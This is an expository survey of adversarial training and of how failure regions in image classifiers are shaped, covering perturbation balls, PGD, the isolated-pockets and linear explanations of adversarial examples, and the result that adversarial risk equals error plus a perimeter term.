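# Adversarial training and the shape of failure regions in neural networks

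## Failure sets, perturbation balls and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool with small changes to their inputs. Before each update, a search looks for the small change to each training example that makes the network do worst. The network then learns from the altered example with the correct label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as three classes of defence that have held up against determined attack.

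Adversarial training moves a network's mistakes away from the training data but does not remove them all. The remaining mistakes may lie in many small pockets, each surrounded by inputs that the network gets right, or they may form large connected regions. The shape of these regions affects how much can be inferred about larger changes to an input from a guarantee about small ones, and whether someone who has found one mistake can reach others by changing that input further. Most of the research is on image classifiers, and the basic terms come from that work.

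### Decision regions and failures

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. We can therefore treat the picture as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier is a function f that gives a label to every point in that space, whether the point is a photograph of a cat, the same photograph with the colours slightly off, or pure static.

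The *decision region* of a label y is the set of inputs to which the classifier f assigns that label. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, write it as R_y = {x : f(x) = y}. The *decision boundary* is the surface where two regions meet and their labels tie.

This does not depend on whether the label is correct, but the *failure set* does. It is the set of inputs that f labels incorrectly, E = {x : f(x) ≠ c(x)}, where c(x) is the correct label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call it the error region in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

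A toy case shows how failure sets and decision regions can differ. Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, and the correct label is "cat" between 4 and 6 and "dog" everywhere else. The network answers "dog" up to 2, "cat" from 2 to 8, and "horse" above 8. Its "cat" region is connected, but the failures inside it form two stretches, 2 to 4 and 6 to 8, separated by numbers the network labels correctly. The network is also wrong everywhere from 6 to 10, so a single stretch of failures crosses the decision boundary at 8 and spans both the "cat" and "horse" regions.

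With more dimensions, a path between two failures can go around the correctly classified inputs. If the true cats fill a small disc in the middle of a larger disc that the network labels "cat", the failures form a ring, and a path within the ring can connect any two of them. The failures in a connected decision region can therefore form one connected piece or many separate ones.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for paths inside the decision regions of a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In one experiment, they tried to connect an ordinary photograph to a picture of something else, which they had altered until the network gave it the same label. They found a path for every pair, so the region contains failures that are connected to ordinary photographs. Two altered pictures can each connect to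 the same photograph, but if the network classifies that photograph correctly, the route through it leaves the failure set.

The definition of E also needs a correct label for every input, and most of the space has none. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random static and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. They estimated that the resulting images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. Because the samples began as independent static, which already varies in nearly every dimension, the figure is better evidence that the "cat" region is within reach from almost anywhere than that it fills the space. Still, the network confidently calls a vast number of images cats that no person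 would. One can count these as failures, or exclude them because no label would be right. This problem doesn't arise close to the data, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after tiny changes.

### Perturbation balls and robust accuracy

Two common measures of how "tiny" a change is are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so limiting it still allows every colour value to change at once, each by no more than the limit. The *perturbation ball* around an input x is the set of all inputs within a radius ε of it, B_ε(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}. In the plane, this is a disc under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

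For CIFAR-10 the usual choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Each change is hard to see, but an image that uses the full allowance everywhere lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original, roughly 55 times ε.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains why this helps an attacker, using a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The worst change within the ℓ∞ ball moves every input by ε in the direction its weight makes harmful, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96, though each colour value contributes only about 0.0003.

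An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed within an allowed set so that the network gets it wrong. The allowed set is the *threat model*, and it is often a perturbation ball. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of "wrong" in use. The first compares the network's answer on the changed input with the correct label of the changed input, so the network is wrong when the changed input is in the failure set. The second compares that answer with the network's own answer on the original input. The third, which adversarial training uses, compares it with the correct label of the original input. All three agree if the network was right on the original input and the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. Diochnos and colleagues also studied simple logical rules over strings of bits, where flipping a bit can change the correct answer, and found that the definitions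 sometimes gave very different results.

For images, the assumption is safe at small radii but fails at large ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The ball around every picture then contains the same grey image, so no classifier can label that image correctly for every original.

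*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs whose ball contains no failures. Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs on which no attack succeeds. As Salvatore and colleagues note, this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the others did not. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change within some radius alters the prediction, give a lower bound. According to Zhao, these proofs are often conservative, so a network may be robust at points where the proof does not go through.

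Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network that classified 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Its failure set contained few of the images, yet every image was within 8/255 of a failure. The *reach* of a failure set is the share of inputs that lie within ε of some failure, which was 100% for this network. Reach equals one minus the true robust accuracy as long as correct labels do not change inside the perturbation balls.

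### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input with correct label y from the data distribution D, and S for the set of allowed changes δ. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the problem of finding weights that keep this worst loss low on average.

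No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves a point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 and seven steps of size 2, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 255.

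In a training photograph of a cat, one colour value is 100, and the ball allows it to range from 92 to 108. The search begins at a random point in the ball, where this value might be 105 and the other 3,071 are somewhere in their own ranges. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how a slight increase in each value would change the loss. The search uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss, and this value goes to 107. The next step would take it to 109, outside the ball, so the projection sets it back to 108. Projection onto an ℓ∞ ball clips each value separately in this way, while projection onto an ℓ2 ball shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels in a range 16 wide, so a value can cross most of its range.

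The network then receives the altered cat photograph with the label "cat", and an ordinary gradient descent step updates the weights θ to reduce the loss at this point. When the same photograph comes up again, the search starts from a new random point. This matters because searches from different starts tend to end at points that are far apart but have similar loss.

Lowering the loss at one altered point may not lower the worst loss over the whole ball. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, supports the procedure if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, because their loss has kinks and the search stops early. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their experiments, in which the loss on altered examples fell steadily during training.

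They also illustrated what adversarial training requires with a simple picture. A straight line may separate two groups of points in the plane, but if each point is surrounded by an ℓ∞ ball, which is a square in two dimensions, the same line cuts through some of the squares. The boundary has to bend to keep every square on the correct side. In their experiments, small networks could not learn such a boundary and gave every input the same label.

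The method computes seven gradients before each weight update, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. Accuracy on unaltered images also tends to fall. In the 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A faster version uses one gradient step instead of seven. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a single-step attack underestimates how vulnerable a network is. Training with a single step can also leave failures inside the ball.

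### Paths, components and islands

Two points of a set are joined if a *path*, a continuous curve that never leaves the set, runs between them. The curve need not be straight. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), the straight line between some pairs of correctly classified ship images left the network's "ship" region. But each image was joined to at least 220 others by straight lines inside the region, and chains of these lines linked every pair.

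A *connected component* of a set is a maximal subset in which any two points can be joined by a path. An *island* is a small connected component of the failure set, surrounded by correctly handled inputs. *Fragmentation* is the splitting of a failure set into many components.

It is easier to show that two points in a failure set are connected than to show that they are separated. A path that stays in the set proves that its endpoints belong to the same component, but a failed search for a path is only weak evidence that they don't, since the search may have missed one. Researchers also check the label at only finitely many points along a path, so the path could leave the set between two of them. Any claim about connection or separation therefore holds only at some resolution.

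### Three meanings of fragmentation

Researchers count pieces in three different places, and the counts need not agree.

A count of failure regions may cover only a single perturbation ball, in which case it shows whether the failures near one particular image form one clump or several. Separate clumps in the ball may still belong to the same component, because they can connect outside it, just as a circle can contain both ends of a horseshoe but not the bend that joins them.

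Counting components in the whole input space is a separate question. A failure set can consist of thousands of regions so far apart that no ball touches more than one, or of a single sprawling region that comes close to every image. Swaminathan and Akgün make the corresponding point that a decision boundary can pass very near an image, making the image easy to attack, while the decision region around the image remains large and connected.

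Neither of these counts is easy in 3,072 dimensions, so some researchers count patches on a two-dimensional slice instead. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) takes the plane through three training images of the same class, records the network's label at 2,500 evenly spaced points on it, counts the separate patches of equal label, and averages the count over 500 such planes. These patches are pieces of decision regions. Counting pieces of the failure set would also require the correct label at each point, and a point halfway between two photographs may not have one.

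A slice can make one connected region look like several. If a ring doughnut is cut straight down through the hole, the cut face shows two separate discs of dough, even though the rest of the ring connects them outside the plane of the cut. A plane through the input space of CIFAR-10 leaves 3,070 further dimensions in which regions that look separate could be connected.

Fawzi and colleagues show a real case in which the straight line between two images with the same label crosses four other decision regions on one slice. But their search found a bent path that keeps the label all the way, and they had to join several slices to draw it.

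If two points lie in the same patch on a slice, they are also connected in the full space, because the path that joins them on the slice exists there too. But separate patches may be connected outside the slice, and the slice may miss some components entirely. The number of patches on a slice is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of components in the full space.

### Distance, volume and number of pieces

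Mouton and colleagues counted the patches in each plane and also measured how much of the plane belonged to patches that contained none of the three images. They used both measures to predict how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. On the held-out part of their benchmark, the area predicted this better than the count, with an average score of 25.9 against 17.0.

We might hope to change at least three properties of a failure set by training: its distance from the data, its volume and its number of components. An example in the plane shows that each can change while the other two stay fixed. One data point lies at the origin, with a perturbation ball of radius 2 around it. The failure set is a rectangle, 1 wide and 4 high, whose left side is 3 to the right of the point.

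| Failure set | Distance from the point | Area | Components | Failure in the ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bar | 3 | 4 | 1 | no |
| The bar, moved 2 to the left | 1 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| The bar, widened to 5 on its far side | 3 | 20 | 1 | no |
| Four unit squares with gaps between them, one level with the point | 3 | 4 | 4 | no |

Only the move to the left changes robust accuracy. It is the same for the bar, for a bar five times as large and for four islands, so a network that went from the second row of the table to any of the others would count as equally improved. Because the example has a single data point, it understates how much the size and shape of the failure set matter. When the data are spread over the whole plane, the number and location of the pieces also affect how many data points have a failure nearby.

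## Are adversarial examples isolated in ordinarily trained networks?

The earliest explanation of adversarial examples in deep networks was that they lie in tiny, isolated regions scattered throughout the input space. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. Their search succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

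Random changes caused far fewer errors. One of their networks classified images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each (28 × 28). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes chosen to cause errors, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

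So there were failures close to every image, but random sampling almost never hit one. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets", and compared them to the rational numbers (fractions). A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certain to be irrational, yet the rationals are *dense*, meaning that every interval, however short, contains some. Failures might likewise be too rare to turn up in a test set and still lie next to every image in it. They offered this only as a possible explanation, and admitted that they did not understand how often such inputs occur.

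Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but gives every rational number the wrong answer. It is right with probability 1 on a randomly chosen real number, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks, but had not given a mechanism.

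Taken literally, the comparison with fractions also conflicts with how networks compute. The score a network gives each label varies continuously with the input. If "cat" clearly scores highest on a photograph of a cat, it also scores highest everywhere in some small ball around the photograph, so the failure set is not dense. Likewise, if "dog" clearly scores highest on an altered photograph of a cat, it also scores highest on all inputs close enough to that image, so the adversarial example is surrounded by other adversarial examples. Fractions are different because every fraction has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The failure regions could still be very small and very numerous, which is all that remains of the pockets hypothesis.

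### A flat boundary close to every image

Tanay and Griffin proposed another way for failures to be close to every image. Photographs occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible inputs. Training forces the decision boundary to cross the sheet between photos of cats and photos of dogs, but hardly restricts the angle at which it crosses. If the angle is shallow, the boundary stays near the sheet for a long way and passes close to many images.

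Suppose the cats lie at (−1, 0) in the plane, the dogs lie at (1, 0), and the boundary is a straight line through the origin. A vertical line is at distance 1 from both groups. If the line tilts by 81 degrees, it still separates the groups perfectly, but its distance from each falls to cos 81° ≈ 0.16. Both groups now have failures close by, and the failures near each group all lie in a single unbroken half-plane, not in isolated pockets.

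The tilt reduces accuracy only slightly, even if the data have some thickness. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the variance of the data is 1 along the sheet and one millionth across it, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

A flat boundary also explains why random noise rarely causes a failure, so the rarity of such failures is not evidence for isolated pockets. A change of 0.058 in each of 784 pixels has an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. Noise of 0.1 per pixel is longer, at about 2.8, but it spreads over 784 perpendicular directions, and its component towards or away from the boundary is typically only about 0.1. To cross a flat boundary 1.6 away, that component would have to be sixteen standard deviations above its average.

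The mathematics of boundary tilting covers only linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin tested it on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, varying how strongly they discouraged it from fitting every training example. When they discouraged this strongly, the boundary was about 4 degrees from the one midway between the average 3 and the average 7. When they discouraged it weakly, the angle was about 83 degrees, and much smaller, noise-like changes could fool the classifier. They hypothesized that deep networks have a curved equivalent of this tilt but did not test this.

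### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the pockets hypothesis, which Szegedy had helped propose. They argued that networks behave almost linearly around an image, so a small change η raises the loss by about g · η, where g is the gradient of the loss at the image. On this account, any η that has a positive dot product with g and is long enough will fool the network. The failures near the image therefore form a single broad region that contains everything beyond a flat surface.

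Their direct evidence was much narrower than this claim. They moved one MNIST image, a 4, step by step along the direction given by the signs of the gradient. The network's scores changed nearly linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. This rules out fine pockets along that line, but the region could still be very thin in the other 783 directions. Inferring a broad region from a single line depends on the assumption of linearity.

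Comparing models also gave indirect evidence that adversarial examples are not isolated. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. This agreement would be hard to explain if each model had its own randomly placed pockets of adversarial examples.

Later work has challenged the linear mechanism more than the claim about shape. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up, so a linear classifier is easier to fool when its input has more dimensions. But when Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool the classifier looked just as large as before. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exactly where a network switches from one linear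 formula to another along a line through its input space. Lines in adversarial directions crossed more of these switches than lines in random directions, the opposite of what we would expect from local linearity.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST networks with stronger and weaker penalties on large weights to see whether smaller linear coefficients would help. The penalty clearly affected how confident the networks were under attack, but had no consistent effect on how often they were wrong. These results are not evidence that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, because a failure region can be broad without having a flat boundary.

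### Noise and perpendicular directions

A more direct test is to start at an adversarial image and see how far the failures extend around it. If they fill only a tiny region, mild random noise should remove the image's wrong label. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. They added random noise to each image, with a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the adversarial distortion, and classified 100 noisy copies at each level.

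Most did not. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original distortion to drive the images out of the adversarial regions completely, especially for OverFeat, a network trained on ImageNet. The regions around the unaltered images were even more stable. Adversarial images also differed greatly from one another. For OverFeat, usually either all 100 copies of an image kept its label or all lost it.

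However, noisy copies would also stay inside a region that is wide in most directions and thin in a few. An OverFeat input has 146,523 numbers, so noise as long as the original distortion moves the image by only about 1/383 of that length in any given direction. The experiment also recorded only the labels of the noisy copies, not those of the inputs between them and the adversarial example. It is good evidence against regions that are tiny in all directions, but it does not establish that the copies belong to the same connected component.

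Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured width by counting directions. They looked for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible that would each fool the network on the same image. Under a linear approximation of the loss, a short formula gives the maximum. Let α be the fraction of the largest possible rise in loss that is enough to cause a mistake, and d the number of input dimensions. The largest number of perpendicular changes is

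$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^{2}} \right\rfloor,\; d\right\}$$

If a fifth of the largest rise is enough, then k = 25. By Pythagoras's theorem in many dimensions, the squared components of the gradient along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, and 25 components, each a fifth of the gradient's length, reach that limit.

Tramèr and colleagues changed MNIST images by an ℓ2 length of up to 5 and tested whether the changes actually fooled the networks. They tested the second network in each pair only on changes made for the first.

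| Networks | Perpendicular changes that fool the first network | Those that also fool the second | Random mixtures that fool the first | Random mixtures that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages over images, and the most vulnerable images had more than 200 such directions. The random mixtures, which combine the perpendicular changes into a new change of length 5, are better evidence for a broad region because they show that failures fill much of the space between the directions found. But for the convolutional pair, a fifth of the mixtures did not fool even the first network, so that space also contains correctly classified inputs.

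Tramèr and colleagues described the shared failures as a contiguous space of about 25 dimensions. The region has all 784 dimensions, because a failure with a clear lead for the wrong label is surrounded by a small ball of other failures. The figure of 25 measures the region's width at one perturbation length, and in the linear approximation, doubling that length quadruples the number of directions. The length of 5 they allowed is also large, at about 0.18 per pixel, three times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed.

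They also measured the distance between different networks' boundaries. In the adversarial direction, an average image was 1.64 from its network's boundary, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. This supports Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, based on the agreement between models, that networks trained separately make mistakes in largely the same places.

### A region proved to contain only failures

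Sampling can miss correctly classified inputs inside an apparent failure region. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) used an earlier sampling method to find 24 sets of rotations, scalings and shears of MNIST digits that seemed to fool a network almost everywhere, with an average success rate of 95.5%. When they sampled again in the corner of each set closest to the original image, the success rate was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners, and in nine it was zero.

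Their own method uses proof rather than sampling to show that a region contains only adversarial examples. It first attacks an image thousands of times and draws a box around the successful results, giving each pixel a lowest and a highest value. A verification program then calculates a lower bound on the wrong label's lead over all other labels anywhere in the box. If this bound is not positive, the method shrinks the box, keeping the pixels' ranges as wide as it can, and tries again. It stops when it has proved that every point in the box gets the same wrong label. A straight line inside the box joins any two of its points, so the box lies within a single connected component of the failure set.

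One of these boxes surrounds altered versions of a handwritten 5 that an ordinarily trained network labels "3". It contains about 10^284 different images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the average number of values per pixel is

$$\left(10^{284}\right)^{1/784} \approx 2.3$$

This is a geometric average; some pixels in the box can take many values and others hardly vary. Each pixel has 256 possible values, so there are 256^784 ≈ 10^1888 possible images, and the box contains about one in 10^1604 of them.

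The box is tiny even compared with the perturbation ball around the original 5. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05, or 12 of the 255 steps between black and white, so each pixel can take at least 13 values and the ball contains at least 10^873 images. The box contains at most one in 10^589 of them. The count is a poor guide to size in so many dimensions, because allowing each pixel twice as many values would multiply the number of images by 2^784, or about 10^236.

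The method found large boxes in almost every case, not just for the 5. Across five networks, one of them adversarially trained, the attack succeeded for 194 pairs of an image and a wrong label, and the method produced a box with more than 1,000 images for 193 of them. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the median box held 10^486 images, though this works out to only about 1.4 options for each of an image's 3,072 colour values.

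These proofs show that adversarial examples are not isolated points, and Paiton and colleagues argued against isolation again in 2026. The proofs also give a lower limit on the size of a component, since the failure region can extend far beyond the box. Dimitrov and colleagues treated each image and wrong label separately and did not examine whether the boxes belong to one large region or to many.

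### How many regions surround an image?

A much-quoted estimate in *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) seems to favour the view that there are many failure regions. Fort looked for a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images at once, each to a different label chosen in advance. On an ImageNet network with 1,000 labels and images of 224 × 224 pixels, the search always succeeded for batches of up to about 160 images.

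From this result Fort estimated the number of regions around each image with a simple model. Suppose that N "cells" surround every image, each a region where the network is highly confident of some label, and that the cells around different images are unrelated. A perturbation that lands in a cell for every image has a chance of 1/C of giving any one image its chosen label, where C is the number of labels. For n images the chance is 1/C^n. If there are N perturbations to try, one for each cell, success requires

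$$N\left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{n} \ge 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx C^{\,n_{\max}}$$

where n_max is the largest number of images that one perturbation can control. With C = 1,000 and n_max = 100, N is 10^300. Fort gives the result as 10^O(100), which fixes only the rough size of the exponent.

The weak step is the assumption that each cell provides only one perturbation to try. With two images and two labels, we can map which label each image receives under every possible perturbation. If the first map divides into left and right halves and the second into top and bottom halves, overlaying them gives four quadrants, one for each combination of labels. We can therefore produce any combination with a single perturbation, even though each image has only two regions around it. With 100 images whose boundaries are all perpendicular to each other, there are 2^100 combinations, so Fort's formula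 would give 2^100 regions around each image when there are still only two.

The same construction works for 1,000 labels if each image has 999 dimensions to itself. For 100 images, that is 99,900 dimensions, fewer than the 150,528 in Fort's perturbations. Real boundaries are not so neatly arranged, but multi-attacks can exist with only one region per label around each image. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) likewise uses only a bounded number of labelled regions to explain why changing a few input values can alter a label.

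Fort's estimate counts two cells with the same label as distinct if the network is less confident between them, even if the label never changes along the way. Distinct cells may therefore be connected, and Fort did not test whether paths join them. The perturbations were also larger than the usual 8/255, so the estimate covers more than the standard perturbation ball. Fort did find multi-attacks, but 10^O(100) is not a measured number of disconnected regions, and Fort called for a more rigorous theory.

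In another experiment, Fort found a failure region that extends a long way. Starting from a picture of a bird, Fort searched for a perturbation P that would make the network label the picture "nematode", a kind of worm, when P was added any whole number of times from 1 to 60. The network gave that label at all of those multiples, between them, and beyond them up to about 160P. Because Fort optimised P for this purpose, the result shows that such long regions exist but not that they are common.

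Li and colleagues suggested how a few connected regions might come close to many images. Some training images lie among images of other classes, and narrow "bridges" that the network gives the same label may connect them to the rest of their class. Adversarial examples would lie on these bridges. To test this, they removed from the CIFAR-10 training set all images that ten small networks had consistently misclassified. A larger network trained on the remaining images was more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on unaltered images. This fits the proposal, but they did not locate any bridges, and removing the hardest training images could change a network in many other ways.

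## What the adversarial training objective penalises

The min-max objective of adversarial training affects the number and shape of failure regions, though it has no term for either. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2022) proves that, for classifiers with two labels and the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), the objective equals the ordinary error rate plus ε times a kind of perimeter. This perimeter measures only the parts of the decision boundary that run close to data.

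### Error plus perimeter

Suppose the labels are "cat" and "dog", and let A be the set of inputs that the classifier labels "cat". It labels everything else, the complement A^c, "dog". For any set S, let μ_cat(S) be the share of all data that are cats and lie in S, and μ_dog(S) the same for dogs. The ordinary risk is the share of the data that the classifier gets wrong:

$$R(A) = \mu_{\text{dog}}(A) + \mu_{\text{cat}}(A^c)$$

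The adversarial risk is the share on which an attacker can cause a mistake by moving the input less than ε. This works on a dog exactly when there is a "cat" answer less than ε away. If A^ε is the set of all points closer than ε to A, including A itself, then

$$R_\varepsilon(A) = \mu_{\text{dog}}(A^\varepsilon) + \mu_{\text{cat}}\big((A^c)^\varepsilon\big)$$

The dogs in A^ε are either in A, where the classifier is wrong without any attack, or in a strip just outside it. The cats divide in the same way. Subtracting R(A) leaves only the two strips:

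$$R_\varepsilon(A) = R(A) + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A), \qquad \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big[\mu_{\text{dog}}(A^\varepsilon \setminus A) + \mu_{\text{cat}}\big((A^c)^\varepsilon \setminus A^c\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets counts dogs just outside the boundary of A, and the second counts cats just inside it. Both groups lie in strips of width ε along the boundary, so dividing by ε gives roughly the length of the boundary times the density of the data along it. In more than two dimensions, surface area replaces length.

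The penalty ε·Per_ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of a point it labels differently. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, the penalty was 0.948 out of a total adversarial risk of 1. This description also works for more than two labels, where a border between two wrong labels adds nothing to the penalty. A cat image whose ε-ball contains both "dog" and "horse" failures counts once, however the two labels divide the ball.

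### Intervals on a line

Suppose all the data are dogs, spread evenly from 0 to 10, and ε is 0.5. The classifier wrongly answers "cat" on one interval of width 0.01 near the middle. Each unit of length holds a tenth of the data, so the ordinary risk is 0.001. An attacker can also fool the classifier on every dog within 0.5 of the interval. Including the interval, this region is 1.01 long, so the adversarial risk is 0.101.

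If we split the interval into five pieces of width 0.002 and move them far apart, the classifier is wrong on as many dogs as before. But each piece now puts its own stretch of width 1.002 at risk, so the adversarial risk rises to 0.501.

| Where the classifier wrongly answers "cat" | Ordinary risk | Penalty | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval of width 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
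| Five intervals of width 0.002, more than 1 apart | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Five intervals of width 0.002, with gaps of 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.141 |
| One interval of width 0.41 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Any number of intervals more than 0.5 from all data | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between the pieces matters as much as their number. Five pieces with gaps of 0.1 put nearly the same dogs at risk, so the penalty is little more than for one piece. If the classifier also labels the gaps "cat", it misclassifies 41 times as many dogs, but the adversarial risk stays at 0.141. The objective therefore penalises fragmentation only when the pieces are far enough apart to put different data at risk, and it hardly distinguishes separate pieces from a single block when the gaps are well below ε.

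The last row of the table covers failures that no attack within the threat model can reach. Even a million islands beyond 10.5 would add nothing to the objective. An interval that begins at 10.2 is also outside the data, but it adds 0.03 to the objective because an attacker can push the dogs between 9.7 and 10 into it. In higher dimensions the shape of each piece matters too, and the isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum number of inputs that a failure set of a given size can endanger.

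### The cost of a correct boundary

In these examples, every "cat" answer was a mistake, so the perimeter of A was also the perimeter of the failure set. Usually some inputs really are cats, and the penalty applies to the whole decision boundary near the data, including the parts that are in the right place.

Suppose the data are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with dogs below 5 and cats above. A classifier that switches at 5 makes no mistakes, but an attacker can fool it on everything within 0.5 of the boundary, so its adversarial risk is 0.1. If it switches at 5.3, it gets the cats between 5 and 5.3 wrong, which adds 0.03 to the ordinary risk. The penalty falls by the same 0.03, because fewer correctly classified inputs are now close to the boundary. So a strip of failures up to ε wide can lie along the border between two touching classes without raising the objective.

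The objective can even favour a classifier with more failures. Suppose all the cats lie between 4.6 and 5.4, with dogs on both sides. A classifier that labels everything correctly has an adversarial risk of 0.18, because an attacker can fool it on all the cats (0.08) and on the dogs within 0.5 of them (0.10). A classifier that answers "dog" everywhere fails on the whole connected stretch of cats, but its adversarial risk is only 0.08, because it has no boundary and an attacker can't change its answer on the dogs.

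Both examples depend on cats and dogs being less than 2ε apart. If the classes are further apart, a classifier can label every ball correctly and bring the adversarial risk to zero. Photographs at a radius of 8/255 are closer to the case where the classes are further apart, since changes that small do not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

### Islands smaller than a ball

The formula also implies that an operation called an *opening* never raises any classifier's adversarial risk, as Bungert and colleagues proved. The opening keeps only the parts of the "cat" region that lie in some ball of radius ε wholly inside the region. It relabels the rest "dog", including any island too small to contain such a ball.

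A removed point cannot be the centre of a ball of radius ε that fits inside the "cat" region, so it has a "dog" answer less than ε away. If the point is a cat, an attacker could already fool the classifier on it, so removing it makes no difference. A cat whose whole ball was inside the region keeps that ball. Attacks on dogs can only become harder, since there are now fewer "cat" answers near each dog. Any "cat" island too small to contain a ball of radius ε can therefore be removed without making the classifier easier to fool, and the same argument applies to small "dog" islands.

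A classifier with the lowest possible adversarial risk can still have such islands, since removing one may leave the risk unchanged. Often many classifiers achieve the lowest risk, and their regions can have different numbers of pieces. Bungert and colleagues give an example with four data points in the plane. With ε = 1, we can put cats at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and dogs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A classifier has zero adversarial risk if it answers "cat" in the discs of radius 1 around the two cats and "dog" in the discs around the two dogs, whatever it answers elsewhere. The smallest possible "cat" region is the two cat discs, which are separate pieces. The largest is the whole plane except the two dog discs, which is connected. Regions between these two can have any number of extra islands outside the four discs.

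If two "cat" regions both achieve the lowest adversarial risk, so do their overlap and their union. So in general there is a smallest such region and a largest one, apart from differences on sets of measure zero. One can choose the smallest so that each of its pieces contains a ball of radius ε, and the largest so that each piece of the corresponding "dog" region contains one.

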